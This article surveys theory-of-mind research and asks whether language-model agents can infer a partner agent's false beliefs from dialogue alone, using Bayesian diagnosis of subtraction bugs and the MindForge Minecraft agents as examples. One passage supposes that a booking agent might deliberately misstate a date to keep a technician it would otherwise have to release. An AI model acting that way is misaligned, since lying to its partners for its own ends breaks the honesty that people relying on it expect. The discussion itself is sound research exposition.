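# Theory of mind through dialogue alone: can language-model agents infer what a partner wrongly believes?

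## What one agent can know of another's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict from these what they will do. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a paper on chimpanzees. They called the ability a theory for two reasons: nobody can observe a mental state directly, and the states that one infers serve to predict behaviour. Most uses of it are mundane. Someone who sees a woman searching through her purse supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. (The example comes from the entry on theory of mind in the OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.)

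A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and messages, usually with a memory and tools such as a web browser. At each step, the model reads a description of the situation and writes what to do next. The program carries this out and adds the result to what the model reads next. An agent's internal state comprises its instructions, its memory, any beliefs it has recorded, and the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. When two agents work together, neither normally sees the other's internal state. If one is wrong about something, the other must infer this from what its partner writes and, sometimes, from what its partner does.

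### The false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff's experiment shows why mistakes matter to the study of theory of mind. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. She could have done so by attributing a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, or just by knowing how to get at bananas.

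Several commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw that a better test would need someone with a false belief. Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning with an example in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose a hungry person comes looking for chocolate that is in a basket. An observer who predicts that the person will look in the basket may have attributed a belief to that person, or may have relied only on where the chocolate actually is. Both methods give the same prediction as long as the person's belief is true. If the person is mistaken, an observer who relies only on the chocolate's actual location gets the answer wrong.

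In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children can tell what someone else wrongly believes. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, the object is moved while the character is away, and the child says where the character will look for it. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the first place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since the children in the middle group had forgotten where the object started in only about a fifth of their errors. In a simpler version from 1985, which became the standard, Sally leaves her chocolate in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket.

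Younger children name the object's real location so consistently that they score below chance, and the OECS entry reports the same rise from below chance to above it in every culture that researchers have compared. People's own knowledge still biases their judgments in adulthood. Birch and Bloom (2007), discussed in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that adults who knew where an object was overestimated the chance that a mistaken character would look there.

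Bloom and German want psychologists to stop treating the false-belief task as the test of theory of mind. To pass, a child also has to follow a story, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version that doesn't involve belief, in which somebody photographs a scene, rearranges it and asks what the photograph shows. Children also show signs of theory of mind well before they pass the task. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf name it and point to it more often if their parent was out of the room when it was put there. They adjust to what the parent knows without being asked to describe it. Research on agents draws a similar distinction between functional and literal theory of mind. Failing the task is therefore weak evidence that a child lacks theory of mind, though Bloom and German hold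 that passing it does tell us something.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief that the chocolate is in the basket is a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is about someone's belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives an example in which Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what color Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. The answer is blue. Beliefs can be nested further, though Premack and Woodruff estimated that people become uncomfortable after about four steps.

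The difference matters in practice whenever the other party is also watching. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, against an algorithm playing an employer who chooses whether to inspect. A player with first-order beliefs estimates the chance of an inspection from past moves. A player with second-order beliefs also considers what the employer expects of the employee, and how shirking now will change that. The models saw only the rules and the history of moves, with no messages. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players did. The other models all earned more when a prompt made them predict the employer's move before choosing their own. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were right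 less than half the time, so a high payoff is not proof that a player has understood its opponent correctly.

Bloom and German's rule that success is informative needs more care with language models, because a model can often find the right word in the text without tracking anyone's belief. Steele and colleagues found that a small model with three billion parameters scored 0.94 on second-order questions when the text mentioned only one colour. When the text mentioned both the believed colour and the true one, its score fell to 0.28, well below the 0.50 expected from choosing between them at random. The model had been copying a colour from the text, and when there were two it tended to choose the true one, as three-year-olds do.

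Larger models do not have this trouble with simple stories. In the same study, three seven-billion-parameter models could infer what a character believed from what the character had seen, regardless of the order of events. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason at length before answering also perform better when the tests are reworded or altered. They attribute the gain to finding the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that it reflects a new form of social reasoning. In these tests, a narrator tells the model what happened and what each character saw, but an agent talking with a mistaken partner has no narrator to supply that information.

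### What a belief is in a language-model agent

Computer scientists have long described agents using the belief-desire-intention scheme, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in 1987. In the compact version given in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), an agent has a belief about the current state of the world and desires that rank possible future states. It uses both to form an intention, which produces an action. The action changes the world and brings new observations that update the belief. When the intention is to communicate, the action is an utterance. To learn what the speaker believes, a listener has to reason backwards from the utterance to the intention, and then to the belief and desires behind it.

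In practice, a language-model agent's "belief" can mean any of three things. The simplest is a statement recorded in the agent's memory or instructions, such as "the delivery comes on Tuesday." Anyone with access to the file can read the statement, and an experimenter can plant a false one. Agents in MindForge, a system set in the game Minecraft, also keep such records about their partners.

A belief can also be a disposition, a steady tendency to answer and act as though something were so. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a way to test whether models have such tendencies. They took 500 cases in each of three fields (whether a patient has kidney disease, say, or whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf) and put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to a model about each. They then supposed that one hidden number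 z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j the supposition reads

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In words, the higher the degree of belief, the likelier the model is to act on it, and each decision has its own threshold. If the supposition is right, an observer can estimate z from some of the responses and predict the rest. For the most capable models this worked well. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%, and a single stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive power of all the responses together. Weaker models were much less predictable.

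Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled new answers from each stretch of reasoning. Differences between the stretches accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models stated. Such a belief depends in good part on the reasoning a particular instance has written, so an agent can know that its partner runs on the same model and still not know what the partner believes.

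The third candidate is a pattern in the activations. Steele and colleagues gave a model a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue. When they replaced one small slice of its activations with one from a parallel case in which she believes the cup is red, and changed nothing else, the model answered red. The slice held the colour without marking it as anybody's belief. A separate pattern, active at the point of the question, determines whether the model answers with Anna's view or with the facts.

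What an agent says and what it does can disagree. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked, then went that way anyway. Three cases are too few to show how common this is. More generally, the study found that researchers could recover the relevant facts from an agent's activations even when those facts did not govern its choice. Smolin and Wilder's coherent models were making one-off decisions, and a long run of moves may well be harder to keep consistent.

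Whether language agents have beliefs in the human sense is unsettled, because philosophers have no agreed theory of belief. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, some identify beliefs with inner representations and others with patterns of behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the leading behavioural theories imply that language agents do have beliefs and desires, but grants that some versions imply that thermometers have them too. Experiments on partners can leave the question open. The experimenter only needs to fix or record one agent's belief and compare the other agent's guess with it. Belief accuracy is how closely the guess matches.

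### Four levels of access

How easily an agent can infer a partner's false belief depends on what the agent is allowed to see. Suppose one agent orders spare parts and another books technicians, and the booking agent reads every date with the month first. The supplier promises a part for 03/04, meaning 3 April, but the booking agent thinks it will arrive on 4 March.

In the dialogue-only condition, the partner's messages are the only evidence about its beliefs. The ordering agent might read that a technician will come the day after the part arrives, and nothing in that message looks wrong. If the agent can also observe actions, it sees a booking for 5 March, four weeks too early, and has reason to suspect a mistake. Access to the partner's written belief record would show the false belief directly, as a note that the part comes on 4 March, but not the faulty rule that produced it. The deepest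 level of access is to the partner's activations, which are not text, so a researcher needs a separately trained decoder to get a date out of them.

Agents that belong to different owners normally have one of the first two levels, and their owners want it that way. The most widely supported standard for such encounters is Agent2Agent, which Google published in April 2025 and which more than 150 organisations back, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Its designers assumed that the other agent would be opaque. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a client gets a card describing the other agent's skills, a task number, the states the task passes through, messages and finished results. It does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The client sees the same "working" status whether the other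 agent has the date right or wrong. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, this secrecy is meant to protect private data and intellectual property.

Many owners cannot inspect even their own agents' activations. A company that rents a commercial model through its provider's interface never receives the weights it would need to do so, and de Haan and colleagues note that many providers also withhold the model's written reasoning or release only a summary. An owner running several agents can, however, let each read the others' belief records, and experimenters routinely do this. A result on partners' beliefs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which level of access the agent had.

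An agent restricted to dialogue has to build a partner model, a representation of what its partner believes, wants and knows. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) discuss mainly human partners in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. They warn that a language model can describe someone's intentions plausibly without keeping the description consistent or revising it when new evidence comes in. They recommend explicit partner models that record the evidence for each attributed belief and how certain the attribution is.

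Whether that advice holds between agents depends on three questions. The first is whether an agent can infer a misconception from dialogue. Unlike a slip or a gap in knowledge, a misconception is a stable false belief or faulty rule that produces systematic errors, such as the booking agent's handling of dates. The second is whether belief accuracy rises over successive rounds, where a round is one exchange of messages after which the agent can update its partner model. More rounds supply more evidence, but an early wrong guess may also become harder to revise. The third is whether keeping the partner model in fixed fields, a graph or logical statements works better than keeping it as free text or relying on the conversation so far.

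## Why a partner's words do not settle what it believes

The agent that orders spare parts asks when the part is due, and the booking agent replies, "The part arrives on 4 March." The supplier has promised 3 April. The ordering agent can tell that the reply is false, but it has at least six possible explanations for the error.

The booking agent may have a misconception that makes it read dates month first, in which case it will also read 05/06 as 6 May. It may not know the date and have guessed. It may have an outdated belief, if the supplier originally promised 4 March and the notice of the delay never arrived. It may have made a slip, writing a date that differs from the one in its own records. It may have misunderstood the question and be talking about another part. Or it may know the right date and be deliberately misstating it, perhaps to keep a technician it would otherwise have to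 release.

The right response depends on which of these is true. Sending the correct date resolves ignorance or an outdated belief, but does nothing about a lie. If the booking agent has a misconception, the correction fixes one delivery, but the agent will apply the same wrong rule to the next. Noticing an error is therefore not enough. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested language models on mathematics tutoring and found that noticing an error and naming the misconception behind it are separate abilities.

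### Bugs, slips and gaps

A misconception is distinctive because it lets an observer predict the next error. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) apply a strict version of this standard to children's subtraction. They call a precisely defined faulty variant of a procedure a "bug", and attribute one to a pupil only if it reproduces the pupil's answers to an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong answers. A slip is unintended, so it supports no such prediction.

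Bugs are harder to separate from ignorance. Brown and VanLehn argue that when a procedure breaks down because a pupil has forgotten a step or never learned it, the pupil usually improvises a repair and carries on, and that many bugs are repairs of this kind. A gap in knowledge can thus turn into a faulty rule while the pupil is working. Some psychologists also separate bugs from misconceptions. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* treats errors due to misconceptions as violations of a subject's principles, whereas a bug is a fault in a procedure. Both produce recurring errors, so a listener can try to infer either one.

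This approach to errors grew out of work by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton in the 1970s. VanLehn writes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that their 1978 studies found a surprisingly large variety of bugs even in ordinary subtraction. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. On a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other, so 5 and 8 gave him a 1. He followed this rule almost perfectly. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

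### Bayes' rule over candidate beliefs

Bayes' rule describes how a listener should divide its confidence among rival explanations of a reply:

P(h | q, u) = P(u | q, h) · P(h) / Σₖ P(u | q, k) · P(k)

Here q is the question, u is the partner's reply, and h is one candidate explanation, such as a particular faulty rule. P(h) is the prior, the probability the listener assigns to h before hearing the reply. P(u | q, h) is the likelihood, the probability that the partner would answer q with u if h were true. The sum Σₖ in the denominator runs over every candidate k, including h, so that the final probabilities sum to 1. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the listener assigns to h after hearing the reply.

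People seem to reason in roughly this way when they watch someone act. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, he walks past a Korean food truck, rounds a building, sees a Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. The paper's model produces the same judgment by multiplying the priors by the probabilities that he would see what he saw from where he stood, believe what he did given what he had seen, and walk as he did given his beliefs and desires. A rival model that assumes beliefs are always true cannot represent his mistake.

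Those participants saw the map, the trucks and the student's whole path, and read no messages. In the dialogue-only condition there is an extra step, because what a partner means and what it writes can come apart. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, make this gap central to their account of human conversation. A listener's partner model, they propose, has settings for who the partner is, how much the partner knows, and how faithfully the partner's words carry the intended message. One can split the likelihood in the same spirit:

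P(u | q, h) = Σₘ P(u | m) · P(m | q, h)

where m is a message the partner might mean to convey. A slip of wording belongs to the first factor, since the partner means one thing and writes another. Deliberate misstatements and misread questions belong to the second, because there the partner's intended message doesn't report its belief about the matter asked. Human listeners adjust for faithfulness. In an experiment that Wu and Cai review, people who heard "the mother gave the candle the daughter" more often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle if the speaker had a strong foreign accent.

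### Two rules, one answer

Suppose a learner says that 52 − 37 = 25, when the correct answer is 15. A tutor who sees only the learner's replies could explain the error by either of two faulty rules. The learner may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Or the learner may borrow but forget to reduce the next column, which gives 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. The learner may also know how to subtract and have made a slip.

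This example assumes priors of 0.5 for the smaller-from-larger rule, 0.3 for the forgotten reduction and 0.2 for a slip. A learner with either faulty rule would say 25 with probability 0.9, allowing for the occasional lapse, and a learner who slipped would say 25 with probability 0.1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.02, which add up to 0.74. Dividing each product by 0.74 gives the posteriors in the third column of numbers below.

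| Explanation | Prior | Chance of saying 25 | After "25" | Chance of saying 33 to 50 − 27 | After "33" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller digit from larger | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Forgets to reduce the next column | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Slip | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

The reply nearly rules out a slip, but the odds between the two rules are still 5 to 3. Brown and colleagues describe the same confusion in a classroom. A pupil they call Max subtracts 284 from 437 and gets 253, and his teacher tells him that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 when he borrowed. But Max has never borrowed; he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. He has no idea what the teacher is talking about and decides that he must be stupid.

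More answers of the same kind would not have helped the teacher tell the two rules apart. The rules agree whenever a column needs no borrowing or the lower digit exceeds the upper one by exactly five, as it does in the ones column of 52 − 37 and in the tens column of Max's problem. If a learner then answers that 63 − 48 = 25 and 74 − 29 = 55, these wrong answers also fit both rules. They make a slip still less likely, but the probability of the smaller-from-larger rule can never rise above 0.625, however many such sums the learner does.

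Thinking longer about the same answer does not add evidence either. Xu and Yu prove in *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) that if a model's reasoning draws only on the question, the answer and chance, it carries no further information about which rule the student holds. Whatever method the tutor uses, its probability of error is at least 1 minus the largest posterior, which comes to 0.39 after the answer 25. A real model may make errors much more often than that. Longer reasoning can still help a tutor notice that a second rule would explain the answer, which Max's teacher never did.

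### Choosing the next question

The tutor now asks for 50 − 27. A learner who takes the smaller digit from the larger should say 37, since 7 − 0 = 7 and 5 − 2 = 3. One who forgets to reduce the next column should say 33. The learner says 33, and the probability of the forgotten reduction rises from 0.36 to 0.96. No number of sums like 63 − 48 could have separated the two errors, because both give 25. When a listener is considering several explanations, choosing the right question can help more than hearing more talk.

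The table gives the losing rule a likelihood of 0.02, not 0, because a learner who follows a faulty rule can also slip. A likelihood of 0 would permanently eliminate the rule after one stray reply. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) does the same in a guessing game where the answers can be unreliable. It assigns a likelihood of 0.98 to a candidate that predicts the answer received and 0.02 to one that contradicts it.

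The correct answer, 23, would also have been informative. It would have raised the probability that the first error was just a slip from 0.03 to about 0.54, if a learner who had slipped would now answer 23 with probability 0.85 and a learner with either faulty rule would do so with probability 0.02.

A standard way to compare questions is by expected information gain, which is how much uncertainty the answer will remove on average. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) applies it to a version of the game Battleship in which one player asks yes-or-no questions about a hidden board. A question's expected gain is highest when "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. By this standard, 50 − 27 is a good question after the answer 25, because the tutor considers both 37 and 33 plausible answers. 58 − 23 would be nearly useless, since it needs no borrowing and all three candidates predict 35.

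People often choose test questions badly. Brown and colleagues built a computer game, BUGGY, in which the program plays a pupil with a bug, and a teacher tries to identify the bug by setting sums and seeing only the answers. One student teacher saw the pupil answer 236 to 23 + 6 and concluded that the pupil writes the bottom number after the top one. He then set more sums with a single digit at the bottom, and every answer fit his theory. But the bug attaches the single-digit number to the end of the other number, whether it is at the top or the bottom. For 8 + 12, he predicted 812, but the pupil's answer was 128. The BUGGY report recommends differential diagnosis, which means always keeping at least two hypotheses and choosing problems for which they predict different answers.

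Even a problem chosen to reveal a student's misconception can leave it unclear. Xu and Yu give the example of a student who says that (−2)² = −4. The student may be squaring first and then adding the minus sign, or may be multiplying −2 by 2. Asking for (−2)³ would separate those rules, but the first rule gives the correct answer, −8. A student who answers −8 might therefore have the faulty rule or might only have slipped before. Asking for (−3)² works better because the correct answer is 9, while the two rules give −9 and −6.

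Students in real classrooms sometimes reach correct answers by following a faulty rule. In *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela examine 20,964 responses to 15 mathematics questions, each with a short written explanation. In 1.6% of the responses, the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, and two questions produced 71% of those cases. Both questions allowed students who held the relevant misconception to answer correctly, which breaks a rule from the teacher Craig Barton that *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) also cites. Similarly, if the next part is due on 04/04, the booking agent will read the date correctly even if it swaps the day and month.

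Language-model agents can run this kind of procedure during a conversation. Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, had one model list three to five things a partner might be after, then estimate after each utterance how likely the partner would be to say it under each intention. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into new probabilities. The agent's confidence is

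C = 1 − H / log n

where n is the number of candidates and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. C is 0 when all candidates are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. When it is low, the prompt tells the agent to ask questions, and when it is high, to pursue its own goal. In the subtraction example, C would be about 0.30 after the first reply and 0.84 after the second.

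The agent in that study saw the partner's messages plus a description of the setting and the characters. The method raised a small model's average score from 3.13 to 3.45, but the score rates the conversation as a whole and doesn't show whether the guessed intentions were right. The method also considered candidate intentions, not misconceptions, and a model estimated the likelihoods, whereas in subtraction anyone can work out exactly what each rule predicts.

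### Must an agent restricted to dialogue fail?

Even if dialogue underdetermines belief, meaning that more than one belief always fits the same words, it does not follow that an agent restricted to dialogue must fail to learn what its partner believes. To reach that conclusion, one must also assume that anything short of certainty is failure and that talking cannot produce better evidence.

More than one belief always fits what a partner says. Brown and colleagues found pairs of arithmetic bugs that produce the same answer to every addition problem. For example, a pupil who says that 38 + 46 = 174 may be adding each column without carrying and writing the number of carries at the front, or may be writing the carried 1 beside the 3, to make 13, instead of adding it to the 3. A determined liar is just as hard to detect, since it can give whatever answers a mistaken partner would give. But actions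 also fit more than one belief. The student who turned back from the Lebanese truck might have been looking for a friend. People can still infer beliefs from behaviour, so ambiguity alone does not make inference impossible.

An agent can act without being certain what its partner believes, because it only has to know enough to choose what to do next, and one action often suits several explanations. If the ordering agent writes the date as "3 April", the message works whether its partner misreads dates, never had the date, or missed the notice of a delay. Two bugs that always give the same answers are also interchangeable for an agent that only needs to predict those answers, but a teacher has to tell them apart to explain to the pupil what went wrong.

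The assumption that talking cannot produce better evidence is the weakest, because a follow-up question can produce it, as 50 − 27 did, and so can a request for an explanation. If the booking agent is asked how it arrived at 4 March, it may reply that the supplier wrote 03/04, which leaves little doubt about the cause. In mathematics, a student's written working provides the same kind of evidence. Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, applied Bayes' rule to each line of people's solutions to equations. If someone turns 2x + 3 = 6 into 2x = 6 + 3, the faulty step is visible, and the method estimates the tendency to make such errors separately from the tendency to make arithmetic mistakes. It could interpret over 98% of the steps that people took. With simulated learners, whose true tendencies the researchers knew, its estimates of five of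 the six quantities were typically within 0.1 of the true values. These conditions were favourable because the learners wrote out every step.

Explanations in conversation are often less detailed. The student explanations Imran and Bulathwela studied averaged 16 words, and some were too brief for human markers to identify a specific misconception. For such cases, they propose asking about the step the student left out, or setting a similar problem on which the suspected misconception would lead to a wrong answer. They generated such follow-up questions for seven cases but have not yet asked students these questions.

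Shared background knowledge helps by changing the priors before anyone asks a question. Wu and Cai cite a study in which British listeners who heard the word "bonnet" were more likely to think of a car if the speaker had a British accent, and of a hat if the accent was American. Similarly, an ordering agent that knows its partner was set up for an American firm should give more weight to a month-first reading of a date from the start.

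Priors can also mislead, and reasonable priors can differ. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) modelled how people judge statements such as "the player believes that there is a red key in box 1" while watching a player move through a maze. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 when each statement started out as likely true as false, and at 0.86 when every arrangement of keys started out equally likely. The second prior favours vague statements, although both sound neutral, because "a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "a red key in box 1". The study shows how much the prior matters, but it didn't test whether anyone can detect a mistaken belief, because the player's beliefs were always true. The observers also saw actions, not dialogue.

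### Where questions run out

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed candidates, so a misconception missing from the list gets none. Suppose the learner who said 33 was taught a different method of subtraction, which adds ten to the upper digit and compensates by adding one to the lower digit in the next column. A learner who forgets to add that one also gets 25 and 33. The tutor has then assigned a probability of 0.96 to the wrong rule, and advice to reduce the 5 will confuse a learner whose method never involved reducing a digit.

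A listener can add "something else" to its list of candidates, and should suspect it more when replies fit none of the named ones. But "something else" makes no definite prediction, so the listener can learn only that a candidate is missing, not what it is. In this case the listener would not learn even that, because the replies fit a named rule perfectly. Brown and colleagues make the general point with a pupil who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s. A diagnostic program that leaves out the copying of numbers can never identify this error. By 1980, Brown and VanLehn had catalogued subtraction bugs from several thousand pupils' tests, and they were still finding a few new ones. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of what a booking agent might get wrong.

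A listener can discover a rule it hasn't thought of by asking the partner to state it, but only if the partner can put the rule into words. Student teachers who played the game BUGGY had great difficulty describing a bug, even when they had learned to imitate it. One described a pupil who thinks that taking zero from any number leaves zero as "Does not like zero in the bottom." Before and after about an hour and a half of play, 24 student teachers took tests in which they saw sets of wrong answers and had to describe the error behind each set. Where a single rule explained a set, they described it correctly in 55 of 168 cases before the game and 75 of 168 afterwards. Every participant played the game, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice.

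A partner may describe its own rule more accurately than somebody else's. But people can follow a procedure without being able to state it, and language-model agents sometimes report doing one thing while doing another. A booking agent that misreads dates may, if asked, correctly explain that the supplier puts the day first. Asking it to write out 05/06 in words is a better test, because an answer of "6 May" would show that it reads the month first.

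## How MindForge agents build a model of their partner

In *MindForge*, Lica, Shirekar and colleagues (2024) put two language-model agents in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks of material and make tools from them. One agent keeps failing at a simple task and asks for help over the game's chat, but it can't describe its own mistake. The other knows the game well but can't read the first agent's beliefs, so it has to work out what is going wrong from other evidence in the chat.

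The team posted this early result in November 2024, and ML Anthology lists a version among the papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The expert agent runs on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The weak agents run on Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3.1-8B, three smaller models that anyone can download. Today's models are far more capable, so the success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The design remains more useful because it sets out each step between a partner's message and the reply.

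### Why the weak agent needs help

MindForge extends Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent that sets its own tasks and acts by writing code. After each attempt, a separate model call, the critic, judges whether the task succeeded and suggests changes. Voyager saves working code in a library of skills. With GPT-4, it succeeded every time at two tasks, collecting a block of dirt and collecting a block of wood. With the three smaller models, it succeeded at these tasks between 4 and 27% of the time.

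Lica and colleagues traced the failures to faulty code and false beliefs about the game, which the critic failed to correct. In their main example, a weak agent that has to mine a block of dirt thinks it is mining grass blocks and needs a tool. The expert tells it that dirt requires no tool, and the weak agent's recorded belief about the task changes to match. The belief about tools could well be a misconception, but we can't tell from one episode how firmly the agent held it.

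Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on records of GPT-4 playing the game and on Minecraft documentation did not fix the problem. The model's success rate stayed at 7% on the dirt task and rose from 4% to 12.5% on the wood task. The training also made the model wordier and worse at following instructions.

### The BigToM template

MindForge agents record beliefs in a format from BigToM, a collection of test stories that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). A language model wrote the stories by filling in a template. In one of them, Mei wants a pearl and has spotted an oyster, but an event then leaves the oyster empty. If Mei notices, she believes the oyster is empty and searches for another, but otherwise she dives for the empty one.

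*Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models* (2024) defines the parts of the template. The causal event is whatever changes the state of the environment, and the percept is whether the character perceives it. The belief is what the character thinks the state of the environment is, the desire is what the character wants, and the action is what the character does after the event. The percept determines the belief, and the belief and desire together determine the action.

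A reader can follow these links in either direction. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested models on three kinds of question about BigToM stories. A forward-belief question gives the percept and asks for the belief. A forward-action question gives the percept and the desire and asks what the character will do. A backward-belief question gives the action and asks what the character must have believed, which is harder because the percept is unknown too. If a is the action, d the desire, b the belief and p the percept, the template and Bayes' rule together give

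P(p, b | a, d) ∝ P(a | b, d) · P(b | p) · P(p)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If Mei dives for the empty oyster, the right-hand side is large only when she missed the event and still believes there is a pearl inside. The expert in MindForge has to reason backwards in the same way, but mostly from messages.

MindForge also uses the template differently from BigToM. In BigToM, the completed template states what Mei believes, so the correct answer is fixed before any model sees the story. In MindForge, a model fills in the fields from a conversation, with no check on whether the entries are true. Lejeune (2025), in *CausalMind*, a master's thesis from the same university, objects that the template only imitates causal structure, since the language model that fills it in has not learned the underlying causes.

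### From a failed task to a reply

Each agent stores four kinds of belief:

- Task beliefs are about how to achieve the current objective, and come from the agent's own reflection.
- Interaction beliefs come from chat messages during the task.
- Perception beliefs come from the game's programming interface, which reports such things as nearby blocks and the time of day.
- Partner beliefs are the agent's partner model. They contain a full BigToM entry for each partner, covering what it perceives, believes, wants and does.

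The process begins when the weak agent fails at a task and asks the expert for help. The designers fixed this rule in advance, so the expert never starts a conversation.

A model call on the expert's side turns what the weak agent has written into an updated partner entry. The prompt for this call asks for a set of beliefs representing the expert's perception of the other agent, based on the conversation and the expert's previous beliefs. Lejeune writes the update as a formula:

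(B̂ₜ, D̂ₜ, Îₜ) = LLM(Oₜ, B̂ₜ₋₁, D̂ₜ₋₁, Îₜ₋₁)

B, D and I are the partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, and the hats mark them as the expert's estimates. Oₜ is the new evidence at step t. MindForge treats intentions and actions as the same thing, because each plan is code that the agent runs.

A second model call then handles perspective-taking. The model receives the conversation so far and the partner entry, with instructions to describe the situation from the other agent's point of view, including what that agent knows and probably needs. The expert writes its reply with this description available. Both agents take this step before every message they send. A round in MindForge has six messages, three from each agent.

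The perspective-taking prompt tells the agent to describe "your current understanding" from the other agent's perspective, which could mean either the partner's knowledge or the agent's own knowledge as the partner sees it. The published examples differ accordingly. The expert describes what the weak agent knows about the forest and the time of day. The weak agent, working on the same kind of task, describes what the expert doesn't know about the weak agent, including its code, error message and inventory. That description would be useful if it led the weak agent to send the missing details, but in the published conversation, the weak agent mentions the darkness and its lack of an axe and leaves out the code and the error.

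After the conversation, the weak agent has to use the advice in a new attempt. Mercier (2025), in *Surgical Interventions for Causal Exploration with LLM-Based Agents*, another thesis from the same university, gives an order for the agent's belief updates in a rebuilt version of the system. The agent forms its perception beliefs, then revises its partner beliefs using the messages and its earlier partner beliefs. Next it revises its interaction beliefs and uses them to revise its task beliefs. Finally, it chooses an action and an outgoing message using all four kinds of belief. In this version, advice about dirt reaches the task beliefs through the interaction beliefs, and the partner beliefs have no influence until the last step.

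MindForge agents also have long-term memory. One part stores details that partners revealed in earlier conversations, so that agents can use them later when taking a partner's perspective. Another stores general facts about the game, such as what an agent needs in order to mine dirt, and a third stores working code.

This process is unlike the Bayesian calculation for the two subtraction rules. The prompts contain no instructions to give rival explanations for a failure, the evidence behind an attributed belief, or the expert's confidence in it. Each update takes the previous entry as input, so a wrong guess stays in the partner model until a later call happens to remove it. The prompts also contain no instructions to ask questions, and in the published conversation about mining a log, the expert replies twice with advice and code but asks none.

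### What the expert could see

The setting is close to the dialogue-only condition. Lica and colleagues state that the agents cannot access each other's internal beliefs and have to rely on communication. However, the expert also has its own view of the game, which may have helped. Its first reply in the published conversation mentions a dark forest and dark oak logs, although the weak agent had named only the task. The weak agent answers that it is in a dark forest "as well", so the expert was perhaps describing its own surroundings and assuming that its partner's were the same. The assumption was correct, but it would still be a small case of projection, which means filling gaps in a partner model with one's own beliefs or preferences.

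Mercier's agents had more information about their partners because they stood side by side in a simulated kitchen and shared the same field of view. According to the thesis, agents in Minecraft may instead wander off and form beliefs about places their partner has never seen.

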